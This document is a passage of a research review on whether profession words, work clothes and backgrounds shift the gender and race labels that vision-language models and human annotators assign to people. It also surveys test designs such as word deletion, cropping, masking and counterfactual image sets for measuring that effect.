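The closest test of stronger models is an older paper, *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Sathe, Jain and Sitaram, 2024). It used generated pictures of humanoid robots doing people's jobs, such as decorating a cake, and asked models whether the subject was male or female, with "no preference" as a third option. It scored each model's neutrality from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model always answered "no preference". With a prompt that described the job being done, GPT-4V scored 0.93 and Gemini Pro Vision 0.89, while the open models LLaVA, ViP-LLaVA and CoDi scored between 0.15 and 0.33. LLaVA and CoDi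 mostly answered "male", but ViP-LLaVA leaned female.

Sathe and colleagues also asked the question indirectly, telling the models to act as a casting director and choose Brad Pitt or Angelina Jolie to replace the robot, again with the option of no preference. The score of Gemini, one of the stronger models, fell to 0.71, while GPT-4V's stayed at 0.94.

These scores do not show what GPT-4V or Gemini would have guessed if forced to choose. "No preference" is also a natural answer about a robot, which has no gender to recognise. In Marin-Llobet and colleagues' work, three small models were just as neutral until the prompt required a guess, so a neutral answer from a larger model is weak evidence that it has no default.

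## Do profession words in the text change what a multimodal model says about a person?

Profession words can change the gender a multimodal model assigns to a person, but they seem to matter much less when the person is clearly visible. In the most informative experiment, researchers gave a model sentences about stereotypically male or stereotypically female jobs and activities. The share of "male" answers differed between the two sets by 51 percentage points when the image was solid black, but by only 3 points when it showed a man and 13 when it showed a woman. That experiment used older models, and tests of newer ones have not isolated the effect of the profession word. All the experiments below concern gender, not race.

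### Match scores in contrastive models

An evaluator can give a contrastive model captions that don't mention a job. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) uses wordings such as "a portrait photo of a man/woman". Changing these to "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse" changes the text vectors, and therefore the scores.

Naming the same job in both captions can change which one scores higher. CLIP encodes each caption as a whole, so adding "nurse" can change the male and female captions' scores by different amounts. If it raised both scores equally, the ranking would stay the same.

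The following example uses invented numbers. Each vector has two numbers. The first runs from female (−1) to male (1), and the second shows how closely the image or caption relates to nursing. The score is the product of the two vectors' first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

| Caption | Caption vector | Man in scrubs from behind (0.28, 0.96) | Man in scrubs facing the camera (0.60, 0.80) |
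|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a man | (1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| a photo of a woman | (−1, 0) | −0.28 | −0.60 |
| a photo of a male nurse | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| a photo of a female nurse | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.84 | 0.60 |

With the plain captions, the model classifies both men correctly. With "nurse" in the captions, it labels the man seen from behind as a woman, scoring the female caption 0.84 and the male caption 0.80. His picture shows little except scrubs, and adding "nurse" has moved the female caption closer to nursing than the male one. The model still labels the man facing the camera as a man, because the direct evidence of his gender is strong enough to outweigh this effect.

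CLIP associates "doctor" and "nurse" with gender. In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) used CLIP to score the same pictures of medical staff against each word. On average, pictures of men scored 0.02 higher than pictures of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". These scores measure how well a picture matches a job, so they do not show whether either word would change a gender label.

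Hall and colleagues found a related pattern. Given gender-neutral captions such as "the doctor and their patient", models mostly ranked pictures of masculine-presenting people higher. Without a matching caption that leaves out the job, we cannot tell how much of this comes from the profession word and how much from a general tendency to rank such pictures higher.

### Pronouns in generative models

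A generative VLM writes its answer one word at a time, and the words in the prompt affect which word comes next. Even without an image, "The carpenter and" makes some pronouns more likely than others. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives the most likely pronoun for various occupations in ten text-only models. For "carpenter", nine models favoured "he" and one favoured "they". For "cashier", five favoured "he", four "she" and one "they". The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo favoured "she" even for architects and brokers.

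The picture has to outweigh the preference that a profession word gives the model, so the word should matter most when the person is hard to see.

Some models have much larger gender gaps when the prompt names a job. Xiang and colleagues found that, on VisoGender's two-person photographs, MiniCPM-o 2.6 was 45 points less accurate for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-vision was 36 points less accurate for men. When the same two models wrote captions for everyday photographs, each had a gap of about 0.1 points.

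The profession word is not necessarily the cause, because the photographs were different and the captions could omit gender, which the VisoGender test did not allow. The two models also received the same job titles but erred in opposite directions, so stereotypes attached to those titles cannot be the whole explanation.

### When the text and the image agree or conflict

If a profession word in the text and the image suggest the same gender, a correct answer reveals little about which one the model used. Cases where they conflict are more informative, because a wrong answer suggests that the model relied more on the text than on the image. If the image gives no sign of gender, the text alone may determine the answer, but there is no correct answer to compare it with.

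Malik and Johansson (2023) tested all three situations in *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*. They wrote 19 sentences about jobs and activities stereotypically associated with men and 21 about those associated with women, each with a gap for a word such as "he" or "she". They paired every sentence with a picture of a man, a picture of a woman and a black image. The table shows the percentage of answers that were male.

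| Model | Male-stereotyped text: man | Woman | Black image | Female-stereotyped text: man | Woman | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 84 | 32 | 84 | 81 | 19 | 33 |
| LXMERT | 84 | 68 | 73 | 95 | 76 | 90 |
| VisualBERT | 89 | 89 | 89 | 71 | 81 | 86 |

FLAVA, the newest of the three, mostly followed the picture. It gave male answers for 32 percent of the women when the text was male-stereotyped and 19 percent when it was female-stereotyped. This difference, about 6 of 19 sentences compared with 4 of 21, could easily be chance. The difference was far larger with a black image, at 84 percent compared with 33 percent. For ten other sentences about neutral activities such as walking, FLAVA split evenly when the image was black.

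LXMERT and VisualBERT often gave male answers for pictures of women, even when the text was female-stereotyped. Most of their errors therefore seem to come from a general preference for male words rather than from the job.

The sentences differed in more than the profession, and some described activities instead of jobs. Each sentence also had its own photographs. The results therefore show the effect of a stereotyped sentence, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of a single profession word.

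How profession words affect newer models' answers when a person's gender is hidden remains an open question. Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked models to guess the gender of faceless workers but did not name the job. Adding the word "nurse" to the question might produce more "female" answers, given how Qwen2-VL responded to that word on its own.

### Adding an article about the job

In May 2026, Jung and Wang asked two models to write a short story about the workday of the person in a FACET photograph. The prompt named the person's profession and required the story to use either "he" or "she". They then repeated the request with the gender-neutral Wikipedia introduction to that profession added to the prompt.

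The article barely changed overall accuracy. The share of stories with the correct pronoun fell from 84.9 to 84.3 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and rose from 90.2 to 90.9 percent for DeepSeek-VL-7B. (Jung and Wang give the Qwen model's size as 7 billion parameters in one place and 3 billion in another.)

Individual answers changed more than overall accuracy did. For every 1,000 photographs, Qwen lost about 46 correct answers and gained 40, while DeepSeek lost 24 and gained 30. Some of these pronouns might have changed anyway if the models had simply written the story twice.

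Telling the models to prioritise the image when it conflicted with the article made almost no difference. Accuracy was 84.4 percent for Qwen and 90.5 percent for DeepSeek, and both models lost slightly more correct answers with the instruction than without it. This is not very surprising, because a gender-neutral article contains nothing about the person's gender that could conflict with the picture.

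Jung and Wang interpret the lost answers as models overriding visible gender to fit occupational stereotypes. This may be right, but they do not report whether the errors were concentrated among people who don't fit the stereotype, such as female mechanics, as that explanation would predict. They also did not test an equally long article on an unrelated subject, so the added text may simply have distracted the models.

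Their measurements of attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input, are consistent with distraction. The article reduced Qwen's attention to the image and spread it more thinly. But this happened to the same extent whether the final answer was right or wrong, so it does not explain which answers changed.

When the researchers adjusted the models to attend more to the image and less to the beginning and end of the text, Qwen's accuracy with the article rose to 88.6 percent. This was higher than its accuracy without the article, which suggests that Qwen had not been using the image fully even without the article. DeepSeek hardly improved, reaching 91.0 percent.

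Every request named the profession, so these figures do not measure the effect of naming it. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* reports accuracy of over 94 percent when the question was simply "What is the gender of this person?", but the photographs and task were different, so we cannot estimate the effect by comparing that result with these figures.

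### Removing or blanking the image

An evaluator can also study the text by removing the picture, either sending the text alone or sending it with a blank image to keep the input in its usual format. These two controls can give different results.

In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) tested six models on a benchmark about social relationships. It has 1,440 pairs, each with an image and a request for a story about a named man and a named woman, such as two teammates who disagree about a presentation. All six models made the woman the main character more often, whether they received the full image, a blank one or none, so the text was enough to produce a gender bias.

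The results for social status were less consistent. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the man had the higher status in stories where the two characters' status differed. Negative numbers mean the woman had the higher status more often.

| Model | Full image | No image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −13.1 | −8.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −3.9 | −5.9 | 2.7 |
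| Janus-Pro-7B | −1.5 | −10.0 | 19.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | −2.6 | −3.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 | 0.6 | 8.6 |

For four of the six models, the blank image reversed the direction of the bias. Some of the reversals are small, which makes them doubtful because the characters' status was judged by another language model that agreed with the majority of human annotators 82 percent of the time. The largest reversal, in Janus, is also doubtful. With a blank image, Janus scored exactly zero on three other measures that depend on sentences about the characters, so it may not have been writing normal stories.

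Xu and Wang's results are useful here mainly as a warning about the controls, because the study did not vary profession words or ask the models to classify gender, which the names already indicated.

Sending only the text shows what answer the words can produce by themselves, but it does not show that a model ignores the image when it has one. The images in this benchmark added little information because annotators had rejected any that revealed the characters' relationship or contained obvious gender stereotypes. A clear photograph of one person gives a model much more information.

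A blank image helps separate the effect of an image's content from the effect of having an image at all. But the blankness itself can affect the model's answer. When Malik and Johansson gave FLAVA a black image and asked for the colour of objects such as tomatoes, it answered "black" 92 percent of the time.

Models can also describe image content that isn't there to fit the text. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model given an all-black image and a sentence about a man washing dishes wrote that the image showed a person at a sink. A model that answers "she" when given a blank image and the word "nurse" may be relying on the word, but the unusual input may also have affected the answer.

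### Tests that change only the profession word

The direct test would be to ask a model for the gender or race of the person in a photograph, then ask again with a profession word added to or removed from the prompt. We know of no published test of this kind for either gender or race.

Kuchlous and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of profession words. They changed "doctor" to "nurse" while keeping the pictures the same, but they measured match scores instead of gender labels. Malik and Johansson kept each sentence the same and changed the picture. So when a model chooses the wrong pronoun after "The doctor and", we do not know how often it would have been right without the word "doctor".

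## Does occupation affect judgments of race, including the human labels used as the answer key?

The experiments on profession words tested only gender. For race, the best evidence comes from studies of people rather than models. It suggests that work clothes can change which race people see in a face, but that the effect is small and occurs mostly with faces whose race is ambiguous. This matters to evaluators because people usually write the labels used to score a model.

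### Business suits and janitors' uniforms

In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) showed 34 undergraduates, most of them White, computer-generated faces above either business clothes or a janitor's uniform. They made 16 faces and changed each one from White to Black in 12 equal steps. The students labelled every face "White" or "Black" as quickly and accurately as they could. Each student saw half of the 16 faces in business clothes and half in uniform, and the researchers varied which faces wore which clothes from student to student, so differences between the faces cannot explain any effect of clothing.

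Compared with business clothes, the janitor's uniform multiplied the odds of the answer "Black" by about 1.2 in the first experiment and about 1.3 in the second, which had 21 students. Students called the most ambiguous face Black 60 to 70 percent of the time. If we start from 65 percent, the uniform would add about 4 percentage points in the first experiment and 6 in the second. The face mattered far more than the clothes. In both experiments, the uniform had about the same effect as making the face darker by a sixth of one step.

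The clothes had the most influence when the face was ambiguous, although this pattern was only borderline significant in the second experiment. In that experiment, the students answered by moving a cursor to one of two buttons. When they called a face in a janitor's uniform White, the cursor swung further towards "Black" on the way than when the answer fitted the stereotype. When they called a face in business clothes Black, it swung further towards "White". Freeman and colleagues conclude that the clothes affected the judgment even when they did not change the answer.

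The researchers attribute the effect to status, because people associate both business clothes and White people with high status. They accept that stereotypes about pay, intelligence or "dirty work" could explain it equally well. Under any of these explanations, the effect could occur even if the students didn't know what share of janitors are Black.

Phạm's master's thesis, *Navigating a Racial Middle* (2024), describes a larger experiment with 502 White Americans but only one face. The photograph showed a man whom people in earlier tests had found hard to classify. Phạm edited it to give him lighter or darker skin, and either a shirt and tie or a construction uniform. Participants said whether he was more White or Black, and whether he was more Asian or Latino. The table gives the percentage who leaned towards "Black" and towards "Latino".

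| Skin and clothing | "Black" over "White" | "Latino" over "Asian" |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter, shirt and tie | 4 | 33 |
| Lighter, construction uniform | 5 | 32 |
| Darker, shirt and tie | 37 | 45 |
| Darker, construction uniform | 34 | 74 |

The uniform hardly changed how many people chose "Black", but it made them less certain that the man was White. When his skin was lighter, 48 percent called him "definitely White" in a shirt and tie, compared with 27 percent in the uniform.

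The large effect was on "Latino" judgments, and it appeared only when the man's skin was darker. Participants may have been using the fact that more than half of American construction laborers are Hispanic, rather than responding to the job's status. Because the study used a single face, we cannot tell how far the result applies to other faces.

### Interviewers who had heard about people's work

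The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began interviewing 12,686 young people in the United States in 1979, seemed to show the same effect outside the laboratory. In nearly every round until 1998, the interviewer recorded the person's race as "black", "white" or "other" at the end of the interview, after hearing about their income, education and employment.

Saperstein and Penner (2012), in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, found that 6 percent of interviewers' race labels differed from the same person's label in the previous survey. One person in five had at least one change. Interviewers' gender labels changed only 0.27 percent of the time.

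The changes in racial classification followed social status, as *How Social Status Shapes Race* (Penner and Saperstein, 2008) had already reported. Having ever been unemployed for more than four months in a year multiplied the odds of being labeled "black" by 1.39 and "white" by 0.75, after the researchers accounted for the previous label and other characteristics. A college degree had the opposite effect. Unemployment and education measure status rather than occupation, so these results do not show how a particular job affected an interviewer's judgment.

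Nearly nine in ten of the changes involved the category "other", and few were between black and white. Many reflect the lack of a Hispanic option. *Still Searching for a True Race?* (Saperstein and Penner, 2016), a reply to critics, reported that 87 percent of people who gave a Hispanic origin in 1979 had at least one inconsistent label, compared with 8 percent of everyone else.

Critics also argued that random mistakes could produce the link with status. Suppose interviewers usually label someone black, but one of them ticks "white" by accident. When the next interviewer ticks "black", the person seems to have changed from white to black. If people whom interviewers usually label black are more often unemployed, such corrections will make unemployment look like the cause of the change.

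Saperstein and Penner tested whether random labeling errors could explain their finding by adding such errors to consistent labels 1,000 times. The errors alone produced an effect of unemployment on the label "white" as large as the observed one in only 2 percent of the trials, compared with 54 percent for the label "black". Mistakes could therefore easily explain the effect on the label "black".

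A stricter method compares each person only with themselves at other times, which removes the influence of traits that don't change. Without this method, people who had been unemployed were 2.7 percentage points less likely to be labeled "white", but with it the difference fell to 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. In *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, Hannon and DeFina (2015) re-examined the results for prison and found that being interviewed there did not make the label "black" more likely. They called the original estimates "extremely fragile".

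Saperstein and Penner reply that the stricter method has little power to detect small effects, and that most of the estimates for unemployment are still in the direction they expected. Even so, the survey is weak evidence that status changes how others see a person's race. The experiments are more convincing because the researchers controlled the face and the clothes.

### When the answer key depends on the uniform

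When clothing leads both the annotators and the model to make the same mistakes, those mistakes count as correct answers. Suppose a test set contains 100 janitors and 100 executives, and half of each group identify as Black and half as White. The annotators label 10 White janitors as Black and 10 Black executives as White, and label everyone else correctly. One model judges only faces and always matches how people identify. Another also uses clothing and reproduces all of the annotators' labels, including the 20 mistakes.

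The model that judges faces scores 90 percent against the annotators' labels, while the one that copies the annotators' mistakes scores 100 percent. The scores are reversed when the models are measured against how people identify.

Comparing stereotype-congruent with stereotype-incongruent people would normally expose the shortcut, but here the comparison is misleading. The annotators labelled 120 people as Black janitors or White executives, and the face-based model's labels match theirs for only 100 of them, or 83 percent. Its labels match for all 80 of the people labelled as White janitors or Black executives. The face-based model therefore appears biased against the stereotype, while the model that uses the shortcut appears unbiased.

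Real errors are probably much rarer than in this example. Freeman and colleagues found a difference of only a few percentage points for the most ambiguous faces, and a smaller one for the others. The risk of error is greater in a test set with many blurred, distant or partly hidden people.

Official records may have a similar problem. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* compares the race on Americans' death certificates with the race their next of kin later gave. People who died of cirrhosis or chronic liver disease were more likely to be recorded as "American Indian", even when their relatives did not describe them that way. Homicide victims were similarly more likely to be recorded as "Black". These stereotypes are about causes of death rather than jobs, but they seem to have affected a label that researchers might take as fact.

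### Whole photographs, cropped faces and self-reports

Annotators who label a whole photograph can use the person's build, hair and skin, but they also see the uniform and the workplace. Cropping the photograph to the face for annotators removes most of these occupation cues, though a cap or collar may remain. The evaluator can still give the model the whole photograph to test whether the uniform changes its answer.

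Cropping photos to the face may reduce accuracy only slightly when the face is clear. *Dress is a Fundamental Component of Person Perception*, a review of research on clothing, reports that people judge race and gender very accurately from faces alone. But cropping doesn't help when the face is hidden or turned away, and that is when annotators have the most reason to rely on the person's occupation.

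Self-reports avoid the problem more completely, because an annotator's reaction to the uniform cannot affect what people write about themselves. However, self-reports measure identity rather than perceived race.

Self-reported race can also change. *Diversity-in-a-dish*, an article on biomedical research, cites an analysis of census data in which about 6.1 percent of respondents gave a different race or ethnicity in 2010 than in 2000. Status may have some influence on these changes too. When Saperstein and Penner compared each person's own answers over time, they found that people were 4.7 percentage points less likely to identify as White after being in prison.

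The categories a labeler can choose from may affect race labels more than clothing does. Tskhay and Rule (2015) showed people faces that changed gradually from White to Black. People choosing between "White" and "Black" started calling a face Black when it was about 42 percent of the way along the scale, while those choosing between "Hispanic" and "Black" did so at 52 percent. In the experiments with business clothes and janitors' uniforms, clothing moved the boundary by little more than 1 percent of the scale. Those experiments used different faces, so this comparison is only rough.

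### Models that invent or alter people

Several studies have found links between race or skin tone and work or income in AI models, but they tested what the models generate, not how they classify people. Van der Linden and colleagues, for example, prompted language models to invent workers and gave the models no picture or description of a real person to classify.

The study also separates two kinds of error that an average would combine. A model may underrepresent a group across many jobs, or it may exaggerate the differences between jobs. Only the second kind shows that the job title had too much influence. The shortage of White workers in the profiles is mainly an error of the first kind. The models also exaggerated differences between jobs, but less uniformly for race than for gender. Gemini 2.5, for example, spread the workers in a job across several races.

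In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) used three image editors (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) to edit 84 portraits so that each person appeared in a new role, such as doctor, politician or cleaner. Two VLMs, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, compared the edits with the originals. Skin was lighter in 62 to 71 percent of the edits, depending on the editor. It was lighter in 72 to 75 percent of the edits for Black and Indian people, compared with 44 percent for White people. Apparent race changed in 14 percent of the edits for Indian people and 1 percent for White people.

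Jobs do not seem to be the main cause of the lightening. Half of the 20 instructions, such as showing the person pregnant or in a wheelchair, had nothing to do with work, and the lightening appeared with both kinds. The VLMs may also have overestimated it. Human raters who scored 500 of the pictures saw about a third as much lightening, although they too found differences between racial groups.

*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) varied family income while keeping occupation the same. It used the image generators of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 2 and GPT-5 mini to produce portraits of people in 210 occupations, with prompts describing each person as from a "high income family" or a "low income family". The high-income prompts produced lighter skin, though the effect was weaker in Grok. This design separates status from occupation, which was not possible with the clothes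 in Freeman and colleagues' experiments. However, it tests how income wording affects skin tone, so it doesn't show that occupation affects race.

The last two studies used VLMs to classify people, but only to measure what the generators and editors had produced. Maurya and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini because it agreed best with reference labels for photographs of 19 people in varied lighting and poses. That check does not show whether the model would give the same face a darker label if the person wore a janitor's uniform.

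### Why results for gender may not apply to race

None of these studies showed a VLM the same person with different occupation cues and asked for the person's race. There is therefore very little direct evidence that VLMs use occupation to classify race, and the results for gender are a poor substitute.

Occupation may affect judgments of race less than judgments of gender, for two reasons. The labour statistics showed that a person's job seldom changes which race is most likely. A photograph can also hide most signs of gender but still show signs of race. For example, a photograph of someone in scrubs and a cap, taken from behind, may show skin on the neck and hands.

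Other evidence suggests a larger effect. The survey interviewers changed their race labels about 20 times as often as their gender labels, which suggests that context can influence judgments of race more than judgments of gender.

The direction of any effect is also hard to predict. When VLMs had to guess the gender of hidden workers, they mostly answered "male", but the equivalent default for race is unclear. The language models invented too few White workers, while the image editors made people's skin lighter. A test of race also needs more than two categories, because one job may make a model more likely to answer "Asian" and another "Hispanic", and a test that offered only "White" and "Black" would miss both effects.

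## How can a test remove occupation?

The most reliable tests vary occupation instead of removing it. The evaluator shows a model the same people with cues for several different jobs and with no job cues, then checks whether its gender or race labels change. Deleting a profession word or covering a uniform takes less work, but it can leave other occupation cues in place or change how visible the person is to the model.

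Researchers have used or proposed six basic designs:

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the profession word | The picture and the rest of the prompt | The word for the job | The uniform, the workplace, words for activities |
| Crop or mask the picture | The face and the question | Clothing, tools, background | Caps, collars, grooming |
| Give the same person a new job | The person | Clothing or workplace | Differences in colour and lighting |
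| Keep the job and change the person | Clothing and workplace | The face or the whole figure | The occupation cue |
| Hide the person | The job | Direct evidence | Posture and body outline |
| Balance real photographs | Each group's share of each job | Which photographs are in the test | The occupation cue in every photograph |

### Deleting the profession word

An evaluator can replace "The doctor and" with "The person and" while keeping the same photograph. If the model then chooses a different pronoun, the word "doctor" may have caused the change. But in a photograph of a doctor and a patient, "doctor" also identifies which person to describe. Without it, the model may make more mistakes even if it never used the job to guess gender. The evaluator can avoid this problem by using photographs of one person.

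Answers can also change for trivial reasons, so the test needs a control edit of similar length that doesn't change the job, such as replacing "photo" with "image". Suppose replacing the profession word changes the answer for 40 of 1,000 photographs, and the control edit changes it for 35. Then most of the 40 changes probably had little to do with the job.

A sentence about a "person" can still imply a gender if its other words describe the work. *GABInsight* (Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues, 2024) tested the text encoders of 12 contrastive models, the parts that convert sentences into numbers. It compared sentences of the form "a person is doing this activity" with the same sentences about a man and about a woman. For activities stereotypically linked to one gender, the "person" sentence was closer to the stereotypical version in 59 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The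 study tested activities rather than jobs, but its results suggest that an evaluator who deletes "mechanic" should also delete "repairing an engine".

### Cropping and masking

Cropping a photograph to the face removes most occupation cues, but it can also make the face larger when the model resizes the picture. The larger face may itself raise accuracy. A plain border around the crop keeps the face at its original size.

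Masking covers the clothes, tools and background with a flat colour but keeps the image's framing. If the mask also covers hair or body shape, it removes direct evidence of gender or race along with evidence of occupation. The 2023 study *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* found a similar problem in the other direction, where methods meant to remove gender removed more information from the scene than from the person.

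Sathe and colleagues object to blurring or covering people because models were not trained on such pictures and may respond to them unexpectedly. The same objection applies to covering clothes. Researchers can measure this effect with a control mask that hides an equal area revealing nothing about the job, such as a blank wall, at a similar distance from the face.

Even a harmless change to a picture can alter many answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, flipped photographs of workers from left to right. Answers about the worker's salary stayed the same for only 82 percent of the photographs, and answers about education for 91 percent. Gender labels may be more stable than guesses about salary, but an evaluator without a control could easily mistake such instability for an effect of occupation.

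### Giving the same person a new job

Pasting a portrait onto a new background changes the workplace without redrawing the person. In *To “See” is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) did this with portraits of 597 people who wore identical grey T-shirts and had reported their own gender. They placed each person in front of eight backgrounds and kept the original portraits and the empty backgrounds. In December 2019, they sent all 5,381 pictures to five commercial image taggers, which describe a picture with a list of words.

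Crowdworkers rated how feminine or masculine each background seemed, from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). The table gives the median ratings and the number of people whom two of the taggers described as women or men. The portraits showed 307 women and 290 men.

| Background | Rating | Clarifai: women | Clarifai: men | Amazon: women | Amazon: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 128 | 359 | 329 | 67 |
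| Wedding dress shop | 0 | 370 | 115 | 9 | 46 |
| Kindergarten classroom | 5 | 164 | 412 | 0 | 21 |
| Professional kitchen | 7 | 57 | 342 | 5 | 177 |
| Mechanic's garage | 9 | 17 | 404 | 0 | 208 |

Clarifai tagged 370 portraits as women when the background was a wedding dress shop and 17 when it was a garage. The portraits were the same, so the background must have caused the difference. Amazon's tagger mostly stopped returning gender labels when a background was added. Taggers return a limited number of labels, so labels for the scene can crowd out labels for the person. A drop in "woman" labels therefore doesn't always mean that the tagger switched to "man".

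This is strong evidence that scenes affected these taggers, but weaker evidence about occupation. A wedding dress shop may suggest a bride more than a sales assistant. Each setting also appeared in only one photograph, so its colours or lighting could have affected the tags. The original portraits had a plain white background, so comparing them with the garage pictures mixes the effect of the garage with the effect of adding any scene.

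Clothes are harder to paste onto a person, so researchers use image editors, which may also change the person. When Seo and colleagues edited one portrait at a time, the editors mostly preserved gender. The average change in gender was between 1.2 and 1.4 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5, although half of the prompts had nothing to do with jobs. In a second experiment, they gave two editors a man's and a woman's portrait together with one of 50 occupation prompts. The results shifted towards the stereotypical gender 84 percent of the time with FLUX.2-dev and 86 percent with Qwen-Image-Edit.

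Edits like these could introduce stereotypes into the test images. If an image editor makes a man look more feminine when it turns him into a nurse, a model that labels him a woman may only be responding to his changed appearance. The editing instructions can also cause this problem. Seo and colleagues asked for a "warm, approachable" kindergarten teacher and an airport security supervisor with a "serious expression", so the edits could change the face as well as the job.

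Adding a description of the person's features to the prompt reduced unwanted changes in FLUX.2-dev. On the five-point scale, the race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for White people. But the description also weakened the requested edits, and if a uniform barely appears, occupation can seem to have no effect. Automatic checks may miss weak edits. On a sample of the original edits, VLMs gave FLUX.2-dev an average of 4.6 out of 5 for carrying out the request, while human raters gave it 3.9.

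Editing clothing can also change how much of the person an image shows. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time. They checked 90 percent of the images by eye, found 98 percent of those acceptable, and regenerated the rest. But the clothing versions showed the whole body, while the original portraits showed only the head and shoulders. An evaluator using such images should therefore compare one uniform with another, not with the original portrait. The study asked models for judgements such as "wealthy" or "poor", not for gender or race.

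### Keeping the job and changing the person

If a man and a woman appear in the same scrubs on the same ward, a difference in a model's accuracy between them cannot come from a difference in their jobs. Testing one job is not enough to show that the model infers gender from occupation, because it may predict "male" too often whatever the job. A model that relied on occupation would make more errors for men than women among nurses, and the reverse among mechanics.

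Researchers have built several sets of pictures that could support this comparison. They differ mainly in how much of the picture changes with the person:

- For *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) had Stable Diffusion draw the same scene with people of different races, genders and physical characteristics. A technique called cross-attention control carried the layout from one picture to the next.
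- Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced PAIRS, a set of scenes from Midjourney. They used its variation command until they had a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in each scene.
- Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, generated workers with Stable Diffusion XL and told another model to turn each man into a woman or each woman into a man.
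- In work published in 2024, Lui, Chia and colleagues, in *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, generated workers, masked the whole person and had a model paint in someone of a different race.
- Chen and colleagues started with 48 real photographs and used Google's Nano Banana Pro to change mainly the face, which produced a dataset called FOCUS.

The table shows the size of each set and how its makers checked it.

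| Source | Size | Jobs or scenes | Groups | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | 170,832 images | 158 jobs | 6 races, 2 genders, 5 physical characteristics | Automatic filters; 97.5% of a race-and-gender sample matched the captions |
| Fraser and Kiritchenko | 200 images | 50 scenes, 20 of them about jobs | 2 races, 2 genders | Manual review |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,924 image pairs | 177 jobs | 2 genders | Automatic filters, with CLIP checking gender |
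| Lui and colleagues | 24,000 images | 5 jobs | 4 races | Automatic filters; crowdworkers saw the intended race in 91% of a sample |
| Chen and colleagues | 480 images | 6 jobs | 5 races, 2 genders | GPT-4o saw the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample |

Image generators can fail to produce the people a test needs. In the samples that Howard and colleagues examined, Stable Diffusion never drew a male midwife or a male maid, whatever race they asked for. Before the final filter, 12 percent of the sampled images meant to show a Middle Eastern woman did not show a woman. Howard and colleagues generated 5.4 million images for 260 jobs, and filtering removed 102 of those jobs. If a filter removes jobs because the generator cannot draw one gender in them, the test loses the jobs in which a shortcut is most likely.

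The person's appearance can also change with the job. Farmers had darker skin across all the races in SocialCounterfactuals, which the researchers attribute to time in the sun. An evaluator who compares race labels for farmers and lawyers would therefore compare different skin tones as well as different jobs. The job depicted sometimes varied with race, too. "Football player" produced American football players for White, Black and Latino people, but soccer players for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people.

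Lui and colleagues' method could cause a similar problem because the mask covered the clothes as well as the face. The image model had to repaint the uniform for each race and may not have made it look the same each time. They also did not balance gender, though they repeated their analysis on a sample in which they specified gender. Crowdworkers saw the intended race in 95.5 percent of the pictures of mechanics but only 86.9 percent of the pictures of doctors. If a classifier makes more mistakes about doctors, the reason may be that their pictures show race less clearly.

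Editing only the face keeps the uniform the same but can put a woman's face on a man's body. Chen and colleagues found that the gender gap in the models' salary answers was about a third larger when the face and body did not match, but a gap remained when they matched. The edits changed the face region about six times as much as the rest of the picture, and they unintentionally changed the person's expression in 12 percent of the images.

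Filters can introduce their own bias. Suppose an evaluator generates 100 pictures of female mechanics whom any human would recognise as women, but CLIP labels 30 of them men because of the garage. If CLIP is also the filter, it discards those 30 pictures and then classifies the remaining 70 correctly. Xiao and colleagues and Howard and colleagues used CLIP to check gender, so their image sets may understate this shortcut in CLIP, and perhaps in the many generative VLMs that use its image encoder.

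Published results from these five sets mainly concern the reverse task or other judgements, such as a person's job, status or salary. Researchers could use the pictures to test gender or race classification, but the existing scores do not measure it.

### Hiding the person

Removing the person from a picture shows how a model answers from the job alone. Sathe and colleagues used humanoid robots instead of people. They asked ChatGPT for three to five actions typical of each profession, then had DALL-E 3 draw a robot performing them. Annotators checked that they could identify the profession and that nothing revealed a gender, race or age. Rare jobs such as millwright often failed these checks, leaving 1,016 pairs of pictures and descriptions.

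They also asked models to choose the robot's race from Caucasian, Asian, African American and "no preference". When the prompt described the work, GPT-4V scored 0.93 out of 1 for neutrality and Gemini Pro Vision 0.96. LLaVA scored 0.33, and ViP-LLaVA and CoDi about 0.14. The low scores show that these older open models would assign a race to a robot, but not that its job determined which one. To test whether it did, the evaluator would need to compare the answers across jobs and include a robot with no job.

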